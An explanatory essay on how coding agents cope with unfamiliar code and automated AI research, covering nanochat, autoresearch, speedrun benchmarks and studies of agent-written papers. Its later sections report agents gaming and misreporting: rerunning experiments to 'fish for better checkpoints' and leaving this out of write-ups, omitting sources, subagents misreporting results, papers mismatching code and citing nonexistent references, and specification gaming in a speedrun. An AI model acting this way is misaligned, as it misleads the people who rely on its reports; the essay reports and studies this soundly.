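To test whether generators improved results or were just something good agents happen to use, Sharma and colleagues repeated the Brainfuck problems with generators forbidden. Opus 4.6 dropped from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh from 79 to 29. GPT-5.4 did as well or nearly as well with generators in JavaScript or Rust as with ones in Python, while Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust. Generators mattered less for Whitespace and Shakespeare, where solutions were often short or regular enough to write directly.

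GPT-5.4 xhigh solved at most five Brainfuck problems in the first study. It solved 29 when it had a workspace but had to write Brainfuck directly, and 79 when it could use generators. The studies differ in several ways, so the first increase doesn't precisely measure the effect of the workspace, but working as an agent seems to have helped a good deal even without generators.

Weaker agents may not have thought of writing a code generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice, based on the successful sessions, to write a generator, build reusable parts, test locally, and correct the generator instead of its output. In another condition, the agents also got a small library of working Python functions for generating code, with no solved problems or test answers.

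| Agent | Brainfuck, alone | With advice | With library | Befunge-98, alone | With advice | With library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |

The numbers are problems solved out of 80. Advice barely helped Sonnet 4.6 in Brainfuck, but the library brought it level with Opus 4.6. So Sonnet could follow the strategy once it had the tools, but it couldn't build them itself. The library did much of the programming, though, since it already handled memory cells and decimal arithmetic, two of the most error-prone parts of a Brainfuck program. Haiku 4.5 still couldn't make use of it.

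More feedback also helped only some agents. When Sharma and colleagues varied how often an agent could run its code on each problem, from three times to no limit, Opus 4.6 improved with every kind of access in both languages, while Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half of Sonnet's output, because it found a reusable approach early and then needed little output for later problems.

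### How far the languages resemble nanochat

Rarity doesn't explain the differences among the four languages. Sharma and Chopra counted public GitHub repositories tagged with each language and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98 and 11 for Shakespeare. Brainfuck is the most common of the four esoteric languages, but it was the hardest for the six agents, which averaged 35% on it, compared with 48% on Shakespeare and 84% on Whitespace. Brainfuck is hard because even simple arithmetic takes long, fragile code, and few people could write 80 such programs by hand either. All four languages are extremely rare next to Python, so rarity may still account for much of the gap between them and Python, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of difficulty.

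Working in these languages also involves few of the difficulties that nanochat posed. All the problems are easy in Python, so an agent that can translate from Python doesn't have to invent anything. An interpreter shows at once what a program does, whereas mistakes in training code can go unnoticed. Any program that passes is as good as any other, because there is no author with preferences about the code. One passing program was 24,500 bytes of generated Brainfuck, 13 times as long as the one Opus wrote by hand. A person would find it unreadable, so code like that would have been no use to Karpathy's students.

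Esoteric languages are also more obviously unfamiliar than nanochat. An agent that opens a Brainfuck task can see that its usual habits don't apply, and the best agents found a way to use them anyway. Nanochat looks like an ordinary PyTorch program, so its differences are harder to see. Tests on esoteric languages show what agents do when they know too little, but not how well they notice that something familiar has changed. The experiments in which reasoning models fell back on the original solution to an altered puzzle are a closer parallel to nanochat, though they used older models.

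Still, Karpathy's claim that models are bad at code nobody has written before seems weaker after this study. Very few people, if any, had written Brainfuck generators for these particular problems, and GPT-5.4 xhigh wrote working ones in 79 of 80 cases. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the training data of closed models, so they don't claim that the languages were completely new to them. But the agents clearly did more than retrieve finished programs. They recombined ordinary programming skills to handle an unfamiliar language, and they needed a precise, automatic check to do so.

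### Reports from practitioners

Experiments like these have clear tasks and automatic grading. Programmers who use agents on their own specialized projects can report on messier work, although their published accounts are anecdotal.

On 4 January, Willison (2026) quoted a favorable account from Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google. Her colleagues had been trying since the previous year to build systems that coordinate many agents across many machines, and they didn't all agree on the design. She gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description, and in an hour it generated what the team had built the year before. She advised skeptics to try an agent in a field where they are experts and can judge the result. Her experience counts against the suggestion in the Hacker News discussion of nanochat that experts will always find models mediocre in their own field.

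The comparison between an hour and a year is less impressive than it sounds. Dogan was building a toy version, based on some existing ideas, to evaluate the tool, and called the result imperfect. Much of a team's year may go into deciding what to build, and someone who has been through that process can summarize the conclusions in three paragraphs. The agent also started from scratch, so it had no existing code whose conventions it could misread, as Karpathy's agents did. Dogan named the tool but not the model behind it.

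On the same day, Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, after which many harder coding problems became possible to solve. Both models came out after Karpathy's interview, so his complaints and these reports may both be accurate.

However, Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 articles on the blog of Convex, a platform for building the server side of apps. Jordan Hunt and Sujay Jayakar tested how well models wrote code for specialized platforms and documented cases where the models broke rules specific to a platform. These failures are closer to Karpathy's experience than any result from the esoteric languages, because code for such a platform looks like ordinary web code but breaks when a model treats it that way. The models Hunt and Jayakar tested are now at least a year old, and a platform's owner can publish enough examples for the next models to learn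 its rules, which Karpathy could not do.

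## What agents later did on nanochat itself

Karpathy revised his opinion of coding agents within about two months of the interview. In November 2025 he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete and left the rest to agents. In December agents wrote 80% of it, according to the January post in which he also complained about their unchecked assumptions. ccm-design-engineer's *Karpathy*, a summary of later remarks, says that he has not typed a line of code since December.

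On 26 February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He credited the newer models' quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity, but said that the judgment came with "a number of asterisks". Nanochat was an exception, since he had reported earlier that month that agents still couldn't improve it on their own.

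### Failures in early 2026

By then nanochat had a leaderboard for "time to GPT-2". It measures how long a machine with eight H100s takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. The nanochat README lists 3.04 hours for 29 January and 2.91 hours for 2 February.

Yuchen Jin of the University of Washington gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 each a copy of the nanochat code and let them work overnight. According to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), Opus cut the training time from 174.42 minutes to 171.40 (1.7%) through several small changes, such as adjusting a compiler setting. Codex used the GPUs more fully, but its model was worse.

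Karpathy replied that he had tried to use agents this way and "basically failed". For example, certain compiler flags make training 1% faster but can add 30 minutes of compilation. On a three-hour run, 1% is less than two minutes, so the job would finish almost half an hour later. He wouldn't count on a model to notice or mention this. Nanochat also converts numbers to a more precise format before it computes the loss. Removing the conversion saves memory and time, but only a controlled experiment can show whether the model gets worse. As with DDP, an agent could easily mistake this deliberate choice for an oversight.

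Agents made mistakes on simpler jobs too. Opus deleted comments unrelated to its task. It broke the style rules in CLAUDE.md, although it could list every violation when Karpathy asked. Once it named 12 as the best value for a setting when its own table showed 20 was better. Karpathy still found agents very useful for well-defined tasks under supervision. Two attempts at a fully automatic experiment loop had failed, and he had ideas for a third.

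*Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* describes a team of four Claude and four Codex agents, each with its own GPU. Their job was to remove nanochat's logit softcap, a function that keeps the model's output scores within a fixed range, without making the model worse. In one arrangement they worked independently, and in another a "chief scientist" agent assigned work to junior ones. The agents were very good at implementing well-described ideas, but their own ideas were poor. They left out strong baselines, didn't properly test which part of a change mattered, and didn't control for running time or computation.

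One agent presented as a discovery that a network with a larger hidden size (longer internal vectors) reaches a lower validation loss, which is the prediction error on text held back from training. This is nearly always true when the larger network can use more computation. Doubling the hidden size roughly quadruples the weights in the main matrices and the work per token. A fair comparison would then train the smaller network on about four times as much text, or at least train both for the same time.

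### How autoresearch works

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small public project that runs on a single GPU. It has three important files. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and the evaluation, which the agent may not change. `train.py` contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop in 630 lines. `program.md` contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes. The loop, as Data Science Dojo explains it, goes as follows:

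1. The agent reads `program.md` and all of `train.py`.
2. It chooses a change and edits `train.py`.
3. It trains a model for five minutes, not counting startup and compilation.
4. It reads the validation score and the peak memory use from a log file.
5. If the score has improved, it commits the change, and the edited file becomes the new baseline. Otherwise it restores the previous version. Then it starts again.

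The score is in bits per byte, a version of the validation loss that doesn't depend on how the tokenizer cuts up the text:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A loss of 2.4 nats per token, with tokens averaging 4.8 bytes, gives 2.4 / (0.693 × 4.8) ≈ 0.72 bits per byte, where lower is better. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

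The five-minute time limit imposes a control that the agent team had neglected. A network with twice the hidden size processes roughly a quarter as much text in that time, so it does better only if its size makes up for the lost training. The agent doesn't need to understand why this comparison is fair, because it can't run any other kind. But the time limit excludes compilation, so it doesn't prevent the problem with the compiler flags. A flag that adds half an hour of compilation would still count as an improvement unless `program.md` forbids it.

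Short runs also favor changes that help early in training. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour session in which an agent improved the score by 2.82%, with the biggest gain coming from halving the batch size. Smaller batches allow more updates in a five-minute run. They may be the wrong choice for a run of several hours, and in February Karpathy had made nanochat's full run faster by raising the batch size.

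### The run on the full project

Karpathy's best-known result comes from nanochat itself, not the single-GPU version. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that an agent worked on a 12-layer model for about two days, tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. The gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Garry's List gives an interim count of 276 experiments and 29 kept changes for a run on eight H100s. If that was the same run, some early gains didn't make it into the final set.

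An agent that tries 700 changes will keep some that were merely lucky. If one useless change in 100 looks good by chance, 700 attempts yield about seven false discoveries. The result on the larger model is reassuring, because changes that were only lucky on a small model would rarely help a larger one reach a different target 11% sooner. This result supports the 20 changes as a set, but not each one individually.

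Karpathy listed the larger findings:

| Finding | Kind |
|---|---|
| Attention lacked a multiplier and was too spread out | Bug fix |
| Value embeddings had no regularization | Bug fix |
| Banded attention covered too little text | Tuning |
| AdamW's beta settings were poor | Tuning |
| The weight decay schedule needed adjustment | Tuning |
| The initial weights needed adjustment | Tuning |

"Bug fix" is a loose label, since the program ran exactly as written and only lacked something useful. Attention is the mechanism by which the network decides which earlier tokens matter for the next prediction. It gives each one a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Nanochat normalizes the vectors behind the scores, which keeps the scores small. Suppose one relevant token scores 2 and 99 others score 0. The relevant one then gets

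e² / (e² + 99) ≈ 7%

of the attention. If a multiplier doubles the scores, it gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 99) ≈ 36%. Value embeddings are an extra table of learned vectors that feed into attention, and regularization keeps such weights from growing too large.

None of the six is a new idea, and Karpathy said the run hadn't produced novel research. But he had missed all of them in months of tuning this code by hand. He has trained neural networks for about twenty years, and he said this was the first time an agent had done the whole cycle of trying, measuring and planning for him.

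On the leaderboard, Karpathy's own two improvements in early February, a less precise number format and a larger batch, together cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76, or 9%. Changing the training data on 4 March cut it by a further 27%, to 2.02 hours. So the agent's two days of work brought a slightly larger percentage reduction than the two February changes, but a much smaller one than the better data. Some of the agent's gain may have been easy to get, because the dataset had just changed and the settings had been chosen for the old one.

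*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports critics' objection that autoresearch rediscovers part of AutoML, a family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that older searches of this kind were "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The findings in the table give some support to both views. Four of the six are adjustments that a conventional search could make if somebody had listed the settings in advance. But a conventional search would have found a missing multiplier only if somebody had already thought of making it a setting.

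Karpathy conceded that the agent tends toward tuning unless its instructions are more specific. For a second round he told it to look for inspiration in modded-nanogpt, the speed contest from which nanochat had already borrowed its optimizer code. The time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. In this round the agent also wrote components that were new to nanochat but came from another project, including a smear gate and an additional connection between layers. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) announced records on three benchmarks for a larger automated system. clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026) reports that on the benchmark based on autoresearch, the system reached the target loss 1.3 times as fast as the best community solution.

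The agents' old habit of expecting code to look the way training code usually does may even have helped, because it lets them notice that a multiplier or a regularizer is missing. In October the same habit made agents push DDP on a program that didn't need it, and Karpathy had to argue with them. In the loop, a bad suggestion of this kind takes up only one short experiment before the agent reverts it.

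### The speedrun study

Karpathy's run was a single run by one agent. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, compares 18 models across 153 runs. The models worked on a track of the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest run through modded-nanogpt, and not on nanochat. Results from that contest can matter outside it. METR (2026) notes that large models such as Kimi K2 use the Muon optimizer, and that, as of April, AI agents had set four recent records on the leaderboard.

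The track counts training steps instead of hours. The model has 124 million weights, and its design and data are fixed. The agent may change only the optimizer and related settings, and it tries to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. It starts from a tuned script that needs 3,290 steps. The human record, a claim that the contest had not yet accepted, was 2,600. The score is the share of this gap that the agent closes:

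gap closed = (3,290 − steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

The agents had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. They knew that a better method existed, but not what it was. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, a reduction of 564 steps out of 690, or about 81.7%. GPT-5.5 got down to 3,234 steps, or 8.1% by the same measure.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the results as they stood in August, of which these are a selection:

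| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best steps | Gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 1.6 |

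The last column matters because Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and GPT-5.5 had closed 8%, the same as its headline figure, so the spread at equal time is about half as wide as in the headline figures. At that point, two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps, almost as much as GPT-5.5's whole gain. Five models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6, still had runs in progress, so their scores could rise.

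Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. They differed in how they ran experiments, which is where Karpathy's team of agents had failed. To claim a record, a model had to train eight times and reach an average loss below 3.27859, a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. These figures imply that single runs vary by roughly 0.0013 (one standard deviation). A change that truly lowers the loss by 0.001 would look harmful in about 29% of comparisons between two single runs. Averaging three runs on each side reduces that to 17%, and averaging eight reduces it to 6%.

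Weaker models often dropped an idea after one run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice failed to benefit from a useful normalization because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together.

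Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, from May, in which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could read the proposals that people were submitting to the contest. They reached 2,930 and 2,950 steps, beating the human record, then 2,990. By the August formula, GPT-5.5's result would have closed 49% of the gap instead of 8%. The comparison is rough, because the May agents had two weeks and some 10,000 training runs, and the staff intervened about 100 times. Even so, both agents built heavily on what they had read, and when the researchers accepted only new ideas, neither improved on the baseline.

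### Why the results changed

By March, at least four things had changed since Karpathy first tried agents on nanochat. The models were better, nanochat was public, the agents had a different kind of task, and they had a number to improve.

If better models explain the change, newer models should do better at the same job under the same conditions. They did in the speedrun, where after 24 hours Opus 5 was 135 steps ahead of Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 was 105 steps ahead of Kimi K2.7. But those models all came out after Karpathy changed his mind, and people disagreed about how much agents had improved before then. *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* quotes one user who thought that only the attention had changed and another who thought agents had gone from a proof of concept to solid junior programmers. I find the second view more convincing as an account of Karpathy's everyday programming,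 but it doesn't explain the success of autoresearch nearly as well, because he had reported that agents "basically failed" at improving nanochat only about a month earlier.

No model could have trained on nanochat while Karpathy was writing it, because he didn't release it until 13 October 2025. If agents later did better because the code had been published, they should still do badly on an equally unusual program that has stayed private, and a model whose training data end before that date should do no better on nanochat than the older models did. Knowing the code in advance can't have mattered much in the single-GPU version, because the agent reads all 630 lines before every session. Public ideas may have mattered more, since Karpathy's second round drew on modded-nanogpt, and GPT-5.5 did far better when it could read other people's proposals.

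The tasks were also very different. In October Karpathy wanted help writing a program that existed mainly in his head, while in March the agent made small changes to a finished one. If that difference explains the results, October's agents would already have been able to tune nanochat, and today's would still annoy him when he cares exactly how the code is written. His trouble with microGPT in April fits the second prediction.

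If agents succeed because they have a numerical target, they should succeed on any program, usual or unusual, as long as a quick measurement captures what the owner wants. They should also neglect whatever the number leaves out. Willison (2026) describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, a Ruby template engine that hundreds of people had worked on over 20 years. After around 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmarks, and 974 tests guarded against broken behavior. Liquid is neither new nor rare, so this success has little to do with unusual code.

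The February agents also had numerical measures, the time to GPT-2 and validation loss, but a full training run took almost three hours and nothing stopped the agent team from making unfair comparisons. In November Karpathy had listed what a task needs before a model can practice it: a fresh start for every attempt, attempts efficient enough to repeat many times, and an automatic score. Autoresearch meets all three conditions, with a saved version to return to, a five-minute limit, and validation loss as the score. I think meeting these conditions, together with the narrower task, explains most of what changed between February and March.

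None of the runs on nanochat tested the original complaint. A lower loss doesn't show whether the code is still short or whether a student can follow it. Testing that would require giving current models the kind of work Karpathy wanted in October, on an unpublished program with conventions as odd as nanochat's, and having the program's author judge the code without knowing who wrote it. A second test would run the autumn 2025 models through autoresearch. If they also found the missing multiplier, better models could not be the main reason for the March result.

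## How agents handle research methods that are new to them

Autoresearch gave agents a working program and a number to lower, but much research engineering starts with a method the program doesn't contain yet. The engineer may have to implement a method from a paper, fit a familiar method into an unusual program, or invent a new one. An agent can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so it matters which one Karpathy was complaining about.

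### Knowing a method and fitting it in

When Karpathy told Patel "They know, but they don't fully know", he was describing the second task. RoPE, the example in Patel's question, shows how someone can know a method and still install it wrongly. RoPE encodes the order of tokens in the vectors that attention compares. It takes the numbers in each vector two at a time and treats each pair as an arrow. For a token at position m, it turns the arrow by an angle of mθ, where θ is a constant for that pair. When attention compares this token with one at position n, only the difference between the two turns matters:

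mθ − nθ = (m − n)θ

A model can easily write this function from memory, because many public programs contain it. Suppose its version numbers positions from zero in whatever text the function receives. That works in training, where the program passes in whole sequences. But a chatbot usually generates one token at a time and stores the earlier tokens' vectors, so the function receives a single token and gives it position 0. After a prompt of ten tokens, at positions 0 to 9, the next token should get position 10. Its distance from the token before it should be 1, but the program computes 0 − 9 = −9. The training loss looks normal, but in the finished chatbot every generated token gets position 0, so the order of the generated words is lost. The formula is right, but the function wrongly assumes that code in another file will always pass in whole sequences.

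Benchmarks mostly test the first task. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) consists of 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing. In each task, the model receives the rest of the repository, related literature and the paper's description of an algorithm. It has to write one function or method, which is checked with ten test cases. The repository makes the task realistic, but the model also receives the function's signature, which specifies its name and inputs. The model therefore doesn't have to decide where the method goes or what information reaches it. In the RoPE example, a signature with an input for the starting position would have revealed the answer.

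The benchmark uses papers from 2024 to reduce the risk that models had already seen the code, but this protection weakens with each new generation of models. *EXP-Bench* (2025), which covers complete experiments from published papers, found that the leading agents of the time had trouble both designing complex experiments and writing code that ran reliably.

### What hints add

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest whose code nanochat borrowed from, allows a more controlled test because each record comes with the script that set it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent starts with the script behind one record and tries to match the next record. Its score is the share of the human improvement it recovers. If the record fell from 300 seconds to 240 and the agent's script takes 270, the agent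 has recovered 30 of the 60 seconds, or 50%.

The researchers could reveal as much of the human solution as they liked. They used three kinds of hint: pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a description in ordinary language, and a miniature research paper. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. With hints, the four models scored as follows using the search method that did best overall, which tries several changes at once and debugs some of the failures:

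| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43% | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 7% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 16% | 16% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 14% | 19% | 20% |

Longer explanations didn't always help more. o3-mini did best with pseudocode, the hint closest to code, and adding the description to it lowered its score to 37%. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and wrote buggy programs.

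These failures were in the code, since the hints supplied the idea, the contest had fixed the experiment, and elapsed time and validation loss determined the result. The scripts were also unusual programs that people had heavily optimized, so the tasks involved some adapting of the idea to existing code as well as implementing it. Agents did worse on the later records, whose scripts had moved further from an ordinary training program, but the later improvements may have been harder in themselves.

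One record depends on FlexAttention, a PyTorch component for custom kinds of attention. PyTorch released it in August 2024, possibly after the training data for o3-mini and R1 ended. To test whether missing knowledge was the problem, the researchers added a blog post about FlexAttention, with examples, to the context window. o3-mini's score fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%. The drops are small, but the documentation didn't make up for any knowledge the models lacked.

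In another test, o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup but only about 20% of the second, and none of the third. When it started the second task from the human script instead, it recovered 60%. Cuadron and Gupta later saw a milder version of this with much stronger agents, which failed more often when building on code they had already broken.

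All four models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. By May 2026, two agents could beat the human record on one track of the same contest when they had other people's proposals to build on.

### Searching for a method without the paper

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested the third task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents tried to develop a new method for post-training, the training a model gets after pretraining. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. They could succeed with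 any method that worked as well as SDPO.

Neither method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but it also made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

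The main failure here was in the idea. Both agents wrote programs that trained models and produced scores, but their methods contributed little.

The agents also reported their work poorly. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both models explained their mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye don't settle whether the models meant to cheat,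 but they conclude that a person would have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished. Their results are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized details of it. Astra got the highest score with a method it derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never named SDPO as a source, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Its score is therefore better evidence of memory and implementation than of invention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented a change of its own that contributed little to its score.

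The researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but neither Fable 5 nor the models that remembered SDPO matched the original result. These runs suggest that the first task, implementing a described method, was still a problem in autumn 2026. The cause could be faulty code, badly chosen settings or a lack of persistence.

Epoch's comparison is demanding because SDPO is a published success, and most ideas that human researchers try are not. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

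### When agents beat researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, compared agents with people on a different kind of problem. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten undesirable behaviors out of a language model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They worked on one behavior at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single GPU and measured the result on public benchmarks.

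Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the best agent methods did better than theirs. The strongest agent methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so they were more than tricks for raising particular scores. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

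This is evidence against the view that agents can't develop useful methods. But the researchers had only one working day, which is very little time for research, and comparing them with the best agent methods favors the agents. The agents could also read the literature, so the study doesn't show how much of a winning method was new. As with autoresearch, they had short runs and an automatic score, whereas Epoch's agents had to beat a strong baseline without outside sources.

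Whether an agent tries new ideas also depends on the model. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, compares models in a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains from shortening the training schedule. Every run of those two models cut it from 10.5 passes through the images to between 9.0 and 9.75.

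### Two unpublished questions

A contest supplies the question and the measure of success, but in most research someone also has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had to write its own paper answering each question, and members of the original research team reviewed it. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data reaching TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, have changed in character.

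The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, GPUs for experiments and web access. They did all the engineering, including getting crashing GPU machines to work, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce their results. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the harness. Nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

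The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized the experiment design most, and didn't object to the agents' first ideas, which resembled the reviewers' own. Within fourteen hours, the TabPFN agent had considered and rejected six approaches after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. It then spent most of the remaining time supporting the claim that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work.

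Six failures are poor evidence for such a broad conclusion. If one in ten plausible signals revealed a change in the data, six signals picked at random would all miss it about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Even the agent's own automatic reviewer objected that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish the claim.

The agents had such a reviewer throughout, and in about fifteen rounds it never accepted a draft. It found many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later named, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both could have started again, since they finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

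Reporting was a smaller problem. The papers were hard to read and exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS could have rejected them without review. But Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in the final versions. The subagents to which the main agent delegated work misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

To test whether the harness had caused the problems, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed, a clear improvement on the first run. But it used up its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, so it had little left to test the best one properly. It also made no new contribution.

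Two projects can't establish how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. The agents had to deliver a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Some members of the core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretation. But Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and logs where they could, and the low scores are hard to explain by differences in taste.

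### What reviewers find in the code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied many more papers, written by somewhat older models. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5 each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for a total of 117 papers that cost about $9 each.

An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, another leading AI conference. But this reviewer barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, whereas human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher.

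Agents that could also inspect the code and logs gave lower scores, by 0.85 points for Claude Code. The researchers then checked every paper by hand:

| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Nonexistent or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

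The first two problems are in how the agents reported their work, and the last two are mainly in how they designed experiments. Codex was the most honest of the three agents, partly because it planned few experiments and often called its papers pilot studies. This also left the papers with little evidence. Kimi Code planned more than twice as many experiments per paper but didn't carry them out properly. Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

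More computing power didn't improve Codex's results. When it repeated its GPU-based projects on eight H100s instead of one older GPU, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. All three agents also kept to familiar languages. They wrote their experiments in Python with some shell scripts, even in operating system design, where C or C++ would have been more natural.

The rate of false reporting was much higher than in the two projects with Opus 4.8, but two projects are too few to show that the newer model is more honest. Even if 31% of Opus 4.8's papers had mismatches, two papers would both be clean about 48% of the time (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, which may have reduced false reporting.

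*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave agents research context comparable to what human researchers had when they worked on 152 papers that ICLR later selected for talks. Across 456 runs at different stages of the research, the agents often failed to arrive at the researchers' key decisions. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than a rejection by experts, because a different decision may be just as good.

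### Whether unfamiliar code is the limit

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues struggled with choosing tests and interpreting the results rather than with the engineering, even though no public program answered either research question. This suggests that unfamiliar code was not the main obstacle. Flawless code would not have stopped an agent from drawing too broad a conclusion from six failed statistics.

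Some failures that look like poor ideas may come from faulty code. Published results show that SDPO can work, so the experiments that led Fable 5.1 to abandon it probably failed because of the agent's implementation or settings. An agent may also reject a good new idea because of a bug in its code, and nobody will have a published result to compare its result with.

These projects also avoided the difficulty Karpathy described. The agents wrote most of their own code and could arrange it in familiar ways. They didn't have to satisfy an author who had discarded the standard components and built the rest of the program around that choice. The speedrun benchmark came closer to testing this, but its published results are from old models.

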